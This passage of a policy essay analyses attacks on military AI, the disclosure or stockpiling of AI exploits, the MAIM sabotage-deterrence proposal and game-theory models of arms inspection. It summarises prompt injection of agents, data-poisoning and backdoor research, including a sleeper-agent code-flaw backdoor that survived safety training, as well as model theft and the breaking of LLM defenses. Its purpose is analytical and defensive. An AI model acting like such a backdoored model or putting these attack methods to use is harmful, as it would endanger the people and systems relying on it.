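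Some models are also more vulnerable than others. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a report that agents built on DeepSeek's Chinese models are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. The figure matches one that NIST published in September 2025 for a DeepSeek model from that May, so it is old. It also comes from the US government, a rival of China's, though NIST described its method.

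None of these tests involved a military system. A military system's exposure would depend on what it reads. An agent on a closed network that handles only its own side's reports would be hard for an attacker to reach. But Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found that the Chinese military has asked suppliers for decision-support tools that gather news and social media through "deep web crawling". An attacker might be able to reach such a tool just by publishing something.

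### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. The simplest form attaches wrong labels to some of them, which makes the model less accurate. In a backdoor attack, which is harder to notice, the attacker trains the model to behave normally except when it meets a certain trigger. For example, a target-recognition system might ignore any vehicle with a particular mark on its roof, yet pass every ordinary test because the test images don't contain the mark.

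Planting a backdoor may take little data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much text. The experiment tested only this harmless effect and does not show that 250 documents could plant something more complicated. In 2024 Anthropic had trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor.

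A foreign intelligence service that wanted to corrupt a military AI system's training data would have to do it months or years before a war, without knowing which data the military will use, whereas researchers in a laboratory can put whatever they like into the data. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) shows several places where the service might get in. The service could change what the sensors record, so that the military itself collects the bad data, break into the database, or alter the finished model. Commercial models make this easier because they learn from public text that anyone can add to.

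There is no publicly confirmed case of a state disabling another's military AI by poisoning. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a good backdoor would stay hidden until its owner used it.

### Stolen and copied models

An attacker can steal a model by taking the file that contains its parameters, through an intrusion or an insider. The attacker can also copy the model without the file, by sending it many inputs and training a new model on the outputs. The copy will be imperfect, but the attacker can use it to practice attacks in private.

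Copying a model by questioning it works well against commercial services, which answer anyone who pays. A battlefield targeting system does not normally send its answers to the enemy. However, a self-steering drone carries its model on board, and if it crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy may recover the model unless encryption or self-erasure protects it. Some military systems are built on public models, which an adversary can study without stealing them. An American attacker could study the public Meta model behind China's ChatBIT, though not the changes made afterwards.

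How much a stolen model helps an attacker is disputed. In RAND's small experiment, an attacker with the complete model reduced accuracy to 8%, while one who knew almost nothing reduced it to 18%, so the gain was modest. *AdvSerial* suggests a larger gain, because most patches barely affected detectors they weren't designed for. *AdvSerial* is probably the better guide to physical attacks, where the attacker can change only a small part of the scene. Zhang and colleagues themselves advise the Pentagon to protect model parameters and training data first, and the same concern makes governments wary of showing models to inspectors.

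### Ordinary intrusion

AI systems run on ordinary computers, so someone who breaks into them may not need special knowledge of AI. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that attackers who already have access often find conventional cyberattacks more practical than mathematical ones. They might switch off the model, feed it old data or change its output before a commander sees it. An adversary could also cut the power to a data center. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defense the first line of protection against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks.

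In many laboratory studies, the researcher starts with access to the system, for instance by editing an image after the camera has taken it. RAND left such attacks out of its scenario, reasoning that an enemy already inside the network could do more destructive things and would have little need for subtle changes to pixels. This makes sense for a single battle, but over a longer period an intruder might prefer the subtle method, because a commander will investigate the loss of a system but may not investigate slightly worse advice.

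Bastian proposes combining jamming with visual deception. A jammer could cut a drone's link to its pilot, leaving the drone to rely on its own software, which a visual deception could then mislead. This is plausible because both sides in Ukraine use terminal guidance.

### What defenses achieve and cost

The most common defense is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own model with altered examples and train it to classify them correctly. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), an infrared patch fooled an undefended detector 86% of the time. After adversarial training, the patch's success rate fell to 28%, but it rose to 37% when the researchers redesigned the patch against the improved detector. The defense held up fairly well, though 37% is the more realistic figure against an enemy who adapts.

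*PBCAT* (2025) reports that patches designed for an ordinary detector had almost no effect on detectors trained by its method. But *ARMOR* notes that adversarial training often needs a larger network, which uses more computing power each time it runs. That matters for a small drone with a small battery. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) reports that existing methods often give infrared detectors only limited protection and make them less accurate on normal images.

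Some plausible defenses make models more vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues considered keeping several models in reserve, so that a military could replace one that an enemy had stolen. But splitting the training data three ways weakened each model, and accuracy under attack fell to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels in a secret order made the attacks less effective but reduced normal accuracy by 20%.

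RAND's preferred defense was to combine sensors, because a printed patch does not affect radar. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes another defense, which checks whether a system that draws boxes around objects agrees with one that traces their outlines in the same image. This check detected a physical patch attack on traffic-sign recognition in real time. Several sensors can still fail together. RAND gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and laser sensors, but it kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and each time it discarded its record of her movement.

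Defenses for language models have a worse record. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks designed for each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An organization can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do, for example by requiring a person to approve its orders, but this sacrifices some of the speed it wanted the agent for.

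Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment. They estimate that once a military notices an attack on its AI, it could develop a fix in days to weeks and install new software within hours, though retraining people would take weeks. Noticing the attack could take much longer. An exploit may therefore work well only for a short time after its first use, which gives states a reason to keep it secret until they need it.

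### What the United States, China and Russia are doing

Most publicly known American work is defensive research. DARPA's program Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) paid companies and universities to build defenses against broad classes of attack, because earlier defenses had tended to stop only the attack they were designed for. GARD produced free testing tools and passed some of its work to the Pentagon's AI office. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, its last year, and nothing for 2025.

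SABER, its successor in practice, began in 2025 with the admission that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". The program is building a red team to attack real military systems, first a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. The team will use physical deception, cyber intrusion and jamming as well as attacks on the models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team will get different amounts of information about its targets, to measure how much access matters.

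Bastian, who managed the program, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal average speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to one. If an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5, and T and C are both 0.2, then R is about 3.3 with equal weights. If the same attack costs much more, with C at 0.8, R falls to 2. Many academic papers report only a measure like P, which makes expensive attacks look better than they are. In each exercise, DARPA wants the team to raise R by 40% within nine months.

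DARPA has not published results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Much of the work is therefore probably still to come.

The methods SABER's red team develops could also be used to attack a rival, and Bastian's slides put part of the program behind a "classified tear line". Some Americans want an openly offensive policy. An opinion article in C4ISRNET (2025) calls for a doctrine of AI countermeasures against China, and the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that the United States should poison its adversaries' training data. Neither proposal is evidence that anyone has carried out such attacks.

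Chinese military writers discuss counter-AI more openly. PLA Daily (2021), the army's newspaper, recalled how the Allies disguised the Normandy landings by sending two reconnaissance planes to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy. It predicted that false data would be used to deceive machines as well as people. By May 2025, the newspaper was offering something at least close to doctrine. It advised forces to attack an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025).

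There is also evidence that forces train to deceive AI systems. Defense One describes an exercise in the Gobi Desert in which one side used decoy guns and imitation troop signals to mislead the other's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. When the deceived side fired, it gave away its positions and lost more than half its firing units. These decoys would probably have fooled human analysts as well. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles and camouflage that works against cameras, radar and heat sensors, but their catalogs do not show how many the army has bought.

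The Chinese military also worries about its own AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from journals linked to the Chinese military. Some warned of backdoors, and others of fake signals, maps and videos that could deceive Chinese systems. Researchers at an army institute have proposed a way to rate how vulnerable different AI systems are. Wang and colleagues point out that journal articles may not reflect what the forces do. Procurement is a little closer to practice. Breaking Defense (2021) found no contract for secure datasets or resilient networks among 350 Chinese military contracts. The requests from 2023 and 2024 that Probasco and colleagues studied include tools to detect backdoors in computer networks. The two samples differ too much to prove that procurement has changed.

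Much less is public about Russian doctrine. A network of websites known as Pravda published millions of pro-Kremlin articles in 2024, and some researchers think they were meant mainly for the software that collects text for language models. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A later academic test found a rate closer to 5%. The network's apparent aim was to influence public opinion, and there is no sign that it affected a military system.

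Russia has fielded one cheap measure that may work against AI. In 2023 satellite images showed car tires lying on the wings of Russian bombers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models struggle to recognize a plane with tires on its wings. Her remark does not show that the tires caused any weapon to miss. The method requires only a scene unlike the software's training images, so an adversary can use it without stealing the model or doing any mathematics. Retraining the software on images of tire-covered bombers would probably defeat the method, but Russia could respond by covering the wings with something else.

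## Why states keep AI flaws secret and prepare to use them

Suppose an American military laboratory discovers that a certain paint pattern makes a common type of image-recognition model fail to detect trucks. American and Chinese drones both use models of that type. The laboratory can publish the flaw so that everyone can repair it, or keep quiet and save the pattern for a war with China. If it keeps quiet, American drones remain vulnerable to the same pattern.

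### Disclose or keep

One way to compare the two options is by expected value. The gain from keeping the flaw is p × V, where p is the chance that the exploit still works when the state needs it and V is its military value. The cost is q × L, where q is the chance that someone uses the same flaw on the state's own systems and L is the resulting loss. Keeping the flaw is better if

pV > qL

This assumes that after disclosure everyone, including the rival, would repair the flaw completely.

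In an example with invented numbers, a working exploit is worth 100 units to a state in a war. An attack on the state's own systems would do 80 units of damage and has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 8. Half of all working exploits stop working each year because the rival retrains its models or buys new ones, so one in eight still works after three years.

| Years until the state needs it | Chance it still works | Expected gain from keeping it | Expected loss | Better choice |
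|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 8 | Keep |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 12.5 | 8 | Keep |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 6.3 | 8 | Disclose |

The table leaves out that q also rises with time, since other people have longer to find the flaw.

The value of an exploit, V, depends on how much the rival relies on AI, and the potential loss, L, depends on how much the state itself relies on it. A country with little AI in its own forces therefore has more reason to keep flaws secret than the United States, which wants an "AI-first" force. Governments may also misjudge this trade-off, because the agency that would use an exploit sees its value clearly, while much of the loss would fall on companies, hospitals and allies.

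A state can also repair its own systems in secret, which lowers q without warning the rival. This is fairly easy for a model that only its own forces use, but much harder for a commercial product, because every customer receives the repair and a rival can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

Flaws in what a model has learned are also harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, points out that developers have to retrain the model rather than simply patch it, and that retraining to block one deception can open the way to another. Disclosing a flaw then protects the state less, but the state also gives up less of its ability to attack, since its rival can't fully repair its models either. The bigger problem is that publication would teach everyone else an attack that still partly works, so there is reason to tell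 only the people who can do something about it. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, proposed this kind of confidential reporting, through the teams that already handle reports of ordinary software flaws.

### Why short-lived exploits reward early action

Ordinary software exploits used to last much longer than those in the example. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined about 200 exploits and estimated an average life of 6.9 years. If those exploits failed at a constant rate, about 65% would survive three years, compared with 12.5% in the example.

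Exploits against AI models probably stop working sooner, because developers replace the models often, though an attack on one model sometimes works on its successor. An exploit can also stop working soon after the developer discovers it. In 2019 researchers found that adding certain text to malicious files made Cylance's AI-based antivirus product classify 84% of them as harmless. According to Hoffman, Cylance said it had fixed the flaw shortly after learning of it.

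If half of all exploits fail each year, a state needs eight today to expect one to still work in three years. It needs 18 to be 90% sure of having at least one, assuming they fail independently. It has to find four new ones every year to keep a stock of eight working exploits.

Finding flaws in a rival's AI model is easier with access to it, because attacks practiced on a substitute may not work on the real one. Hoffman argues that states will therefore try to enter a rival's networks long before any conflict, to copy the model or its training data or to plant a weakness during development. Defenders also have a reason to enter, because they cannot train a model against every possible attack and the rival's networks are the best place to learn which attacks it is preparing. The victim of such an intrusion can't easily tell whether the intruder came to protect its own systems or to prepare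 an attack.

In a crisis, a state also has more reason to use an exploit early if it may soon stop working. In another invented example, an exploit has a 90% chance of working today but only a 30% chance next month, because the rival is changing its software. A working exploit is again worth 100, and starting a war that would not otherwise have happened is a loss of 200. If war is coming anyway, attacking now is worth 90 on average and waiting is worth 30. If it is not, attacking now loses 110 on average and waiting loses nothing. Attacking now is therefore the better choice if the state thinks the chance of war is above about 65%. If the exploit would still have a 90% chance of working next month, waiting is better unless war is certain.

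Hoffman calls this a "use it or lose it" dilemma. It also affects defenders, since a state that finds a serious flaw in its own defenses may consider striking before a rival can exploit it.

Hoffman presents all this as a possible worst case. Real cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response. Exploits that take a long time to prepare may even calm a crisis, because a state can't produce one on the spot to retaliate.

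States also have a reason to delay using an exploit. Brian Drake, a former head of AI at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, suggests in War on the Rocks' *Protecting American Investments in AI* that a rival's intelligence services may wait to attack a reliable AI system until its users trust it completely. In the formula, V grows while p shrinks. A state could hold an exploit back for years of peace and still feel pressed to use it in the first week of a crisis.

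### The US process for deciding

The United States decides whether to disclose a flaw through a formal procedure called the vulnerabilities equities process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default, unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

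*White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that an agency must submit any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. Officials from several agencies then weigh the interests for and against disclosing it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks, runs the secretariat. In its first public count, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal 2023 but did not report how many it had kept secret.

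Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equity Policy and Processes* attributes the charter's publication partly to allegations that attackers had used flaws the government had withheld. In the best-known case, the NSA had reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years before someone leaked its exploit. In May 2017, a few months before the charter was published, the WannaCry attack, which the United States blamed on North Korea, used the exploit to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. This damage was the loss L in the formula, and most of it fell on people who had no part in the decision to withhold the flaw.

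It is unclear how far the process covers AI. The charter applies to "information systems and technologies", which clearly includes ordinary bugs in the software that runs a model. Flaws in what a model has learned fit less well. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an image can fool a classifier, and the charter leaves open whether another such change counts as "newly discovered". A White House fact sheet, quoted in *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017), describes the decision as whether to notify a private company about a flaw in its product. But the company may not be able to fix the flaw completely. And if only the Chinese military uses the model, the United States has no reason to notify anyone.

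No publicly known decision under the process concerns this kind of flaw. Hoffman thought in 2021 that disclosure policies would have to be adapted to machine learning.

China's rules favor the state more openly. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in 2023 that the ministry shared these reports with organizations including a branch of China's main civilian intelligence service. American officials deciding whether to disclose a flaw must therefore consider that Chinese intelligence may learn of it before most users have fixed it.

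### What AI changed in 2026

AI is also changing how quickly people find flaws in ordinary software, including the software that military AI runs on.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software in a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes two skills an attacker needs, discovering flaws and writing exploits for them.

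Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into a single index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic's own analyses also indicated a large advance. Mythos Preview could often build exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, which earlier models had rarely managed.

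The evidence on discovering flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organizations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools already used on the code.

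Attackers benefit too. According to Resilient Cyber's *Newsletter #97*, Google confirmed the first documented case of attackers using an AI model to both discover and exploit a previously unknown flaw. Attackers also don't need access to the leading American companies' models. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to find new flaws.

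AI is helping to find more security flaws, but so far attackers have not exploited a larger share of them. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* cites data from the security company VulnCheck, in which flaws found by AI were no more likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026. The median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack did fall, from 120 days to 80, according to VulnCheck data reported in The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*.

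These changes mostly favor disclosing a flaw over keeping it secret. The rival's engineers are more likely to find and repair the flaw, which lowers p, and other attackers are more likely to find it, which raises q. If the number of working exploits in the earlier example halved every six months instead of every year, only one in 64 would survive three years, and the expected gain would fall to 1.6. If q also doubled to 20%, the expected loss would rise to 16.

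States will not necessarily attack less as a result. A state that can write an exploit within hours of learning about a flaw has less need to hoard secret flaws, because it can wait for flaws to become public and attack before its rival patches them. It matters less that each exploit works only briefly if the state can easily replace it, but the state then needs the best models and constant access to the rival's networks. Uren (2026), in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, argues that the NSA and US Cyber Command need access to every American AI company's models, because nobody knows which company will lead next. Resilient Cyber's *Newsletter #94* cites an Axios report that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

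The equities process covers only flaws that the government knows about. If a company's model finds a flaw first, the company decides whom to tell and when, as CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking?* notes. By helping software makers fix their products, Anthropic may have disabled exploits that American, Chinese and Russian agencies had been saving.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

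Exploits may also be useful as a threat in peacetime. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that builds it can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI, and puts everyone in danger if it doesn't. Other states have a reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could, because the largest data centers are hard to hide and the companies that run them have poor security. A state could begin by spying and secretly degrading the training of a model,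 move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. They argue that the threat of such attacks would deter every state from trying to build superintelligence.

States have sabotaged weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear project in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Those were attempts to stop a weaker state, whereas MAIM would apply between nuclear powers, each able to retaliate.

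MAIM is a proposal that no government has adopted as policy. It also concerns the most advanced AI projects, most of them commercial, rather than the drones and targeting software that armies use now. But it depends on the same stock of secret exploits. A state can parade a missile without making it less dangerous, but if it demonstrates an exploit, its rival will repair the flaw. The state therefore has to keep its threat vague, which makes the threat easier to doubt.

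### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

Much of the criticism concerns detection. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would watch chips and data centers, while the decisive advance might be a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that cost relatively little to build. A state could therefore miss a breakthrough, or attack by mistake after seeing a rival buy chips for an ordinary cloud service. If both sides know this, each may want to strike first.

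Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that inspections could gradually make detection more reliable. They are right that a state with poor information may panic under any doctrine, but this does not show that MAIM makes panic less likely. A state that expects sabotage has a reason to disperse and hide its projects, which would make them harder to observe.

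Another objection is that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast it with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognize the act that triggers retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would justify an attack.

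Hendrycks and Khoja do offer a threshold, intelligence recursion, which they define as AI research that AI systems carry out with no human involvement. They also argue that threats can work without exact limits. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone can see a blackout, whereas a laboratory could gradually hand its research over to AI without any outward sign. David Abecassis also objects, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years.

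Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that stops its program out of fear loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a rival, which would have to divert money from research to protection.

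The risk of escalation seems to me the most serious problem. MAIM depends on striking first, whereas nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side can retaliate after being hit and so has little to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say that an agreed ladder of responses, with regular talks about what each side would not tolerate, would keep attacks limited. But the milder responses may not remain available. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left. Project Glasswing was meant to make software harder to hack.

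Mazarr would protect AI infrastructure so well that an attack on it could not succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see heavy protection as preparation for a bid to dominate. The two sides disagree about whether it is safer for rival AI projects to be vulnerable.

### Would states accept limits on sabotage?

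Supporters of MAIM see it as a path to agreements limiting AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not build inspection systems without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would provide. Sabotage would also enforce an agreement, since a state that broke it could lose its data centers. If they are right, preparing for sabotage could make such agreements more likely. But it would make limits on sabotage itself less likely, because states that accepted them would give up their means of enforcement. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which argues for MAIM, recommends expanding American cyberattack capabilities.

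A ban on holding exploits would also be nearly impossible to verify. Outsiders cannot count secret exploits, and declaring them would make them useless. A ban on entering rival networks would be slightly easier to check, but it would take away part of states' ability to monitor rivals unilaterally and catch cheating on other agreements.

Limits on particular uses are more plausible. Hoffman called for mutual restraint on the most destabilizing attacks on machine learning. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. The disclose-or-keep formula suggests that states would lose least from restraint where q × L is high for everyone. A state that hides a backdoor in a popular public model, for example, may later find it in its own hospitals or army.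 Both sides could give up this practice without losing much.

A broader limit would have to reconcile countries with different interests. The country that leads in AI has the most to lose from sabotage, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals or attacks its models. A country that has fallen behind may see sabotage as its only way to stop the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country such as Russia might even consider preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A country in that position would be unlikely to give up sabotage unless the leader accepted limits on its own AI in return, and it would want to check that the leader kept to them.

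## Why inspections can make an agreement impossible

A state that gives up a weapon will want to know whether its rival has done the same. Inspectors could find out, but rivals have often refused to admit them, even when both sides would have gained from an arms limit. A formal model offers an explanation for these refusals and makes precise the worry that inspecting a state's military AI would help a rival defeat that AI.

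### The fear of secret cheating

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have each promised not to build a certain weapon. Each can keep the promise or build the weapon in secret. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A, followed by how good it is for B.

| | B keeps the limit | B builds in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds in secret | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

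If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models advanced AI development as a game in which two governments decide, at a public review date, whether to pause or advance their programs. Each would rather both paused than both advanced, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. The value of monitoring to a government depends on how much it would gain if both paused.

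Detection can change the outcome if the game is repeated. Suppose that A and B play it every year, value next year's points at 90% of this year's, and go back to building permanently if either catches the other cheating. A gains 1 point by cheating for a year. If caught, it loses 2 points in every later year, which is equivalent to losing 18 points today. A will therefore keep its promise if the chance of getting caught is more than 1 in 18. If the secret weapon were worth 10 points instead of 4, the chance would have to be more than about 39%.

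*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that showing that verification works may make an AI agreement possible, because even fairly impatient states can cooperate if they can detect cheating and respond to it quickly. The states also need some way to punish violations.

### Why fear of cheating is not enough

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why agreements are rare. A government can't easily prove how determined it is, but it can prove what it is building by letting its rival inspect the work. If inspectors could go anywhere at any time, they would catch cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other. Inspections also cost very little compared with an arms race. If secret cheating were the only obstacle, rivals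 should open their factories to inspectors and sign an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can make an agreement impossible because of a transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed inspections of his palaces because he feared they would help the United States overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman built a model to show when such a risk is large enough to prevent any deal.

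### The players and the numbers

The model has two states, a monitor and a state that might arm. In each round they divide something worth 1, such as influence over a disputed region. The monitor can start a conflict, which ends the game, or propose a division. The other state then decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it secretly chooses whether to try to build a new weapon.

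"Conflict" covers any costly step the monitor might take to preserve its power, including war, air strikes, sanctions and an arms race. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike because both sides would be better off avoiding them through a deal.

The values in this table are invented.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.2 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds in one round | 0.1 |
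| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not succeeded | 0 without inspection |
| δ | Value of the next round compared with this one | 0.95 |
| Conflict before arming | What conflict is worth to each state | Monitor 13, other state 5 |
| Conflict after arming | The same, once the new weapon exists | Monitor 3, other state 15 |

At δ = 0.95, permanent peace is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 20 to the two states together. Conflict destroys 2 of this and leaves 18. The new weapon is useful even if nobody fires it, because a state that would do better in a conflict can demand more in return for avoiding one.

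Without a deal, the arming state keeps inspectors out and tries to build the weapon. The monitor can accept this or start a conflict. In the example, the monitor would get at most about 10 by accepting it, so it starts a conflict and gets 13, while the arming state gets 5. Both could do better if the arming state could convince the monitor that it was not arming.

### When a deal works without inspectors

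A deal in this model is a promise not to arm in exchange for better offers from the monitor. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition for a deal that relies only on unilateral monitoring. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(G − P) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is what conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had the weapon, and P is what the state would get if the deal collapsed and it was punished. The state gains the difference only if its attempt to arm succeeds, which has probability λ, and it must spend k to try.

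The left side is the loss a cheating state can expect. S is the surplus, the two states' total gain from having a deal, and it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for good behavior. The bracket is the probability that cheating ends the deal, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the weapon or because it fails and the monitor detects it.

In the example, the surplus is 20 − 13 − 5 = 2, and the temptation to cheat is 0.95 × 0.1 × (15 − 5) − 0.2 = 0.75. With no detection, the expected loss from cheating is only 0.95 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.19. This is less than the temptation, so the state would cheat and the monitor has no reason to make a deal.

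A deal would work if satellites and spies could detect about 33% of failed attempts in each round. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of detection the transparency requirement. It rises when a weapon is quicker to build or would change the balance of power more.

### What changes when inspectors arrive

If unilateral monitoring is too weak, the arming state can raise τ by letting inspectors in. Proposition 3 gives two conditions for such a deal. One has the same form as before, except that τ now includes what inspectors can detect, and the values of conflict include the military advantage the monitor gains from the inspectors' information.

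The other condition is new. After some rearranging, it is

M + Q ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

M is what conflict is worth to the monitor once it has the inspectors' information. Q is what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly:

Q = λG + (1 − λ)N − k/δ

N is what the inspected state gets without a deal. A deal has to give the monitor at least M and the inspected state at least Q, or one of them would leave. If M and Q add up to more than the total available, no division can satisfy both.

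This produces the security requirement, an upper limit on how much inspectors may see. As inspections become more thorough, M rises, until the monitor would rather use what it has learned in a conflict than keep the deal. The monitor may sincerely promise not to do this when it signs, but the inspected state foresees that the monitor would later benefit from breaking the promise, so it refuses inspections that thorough.

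A deal with inspectors is possible only if the lowest level of inspection that deters cheating is no higher than the highest level that is safe. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, the monitoring state would learn of a violation as soon as it would learn of open arming without a deal, so signing would not make it less safe.

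### A worked example

Suppose that inspection of quality τ moves cτ of conflict value from the inspected state to the monitor. Here c is the military advantage the monitor gains for each unit of detection. At c = 5, perfect inspection would leave the inspected state with nothing in a conflict.

All the cases below use the invented numbers from the earlier table, except where the row gives a change.

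| Case | Inspection needed | Inspection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.33 | Any level | Yes |
| c = 1 | 0.35 | Any level | Yes |
| c = 5 | 0.45 | Up to 0.24 | No |
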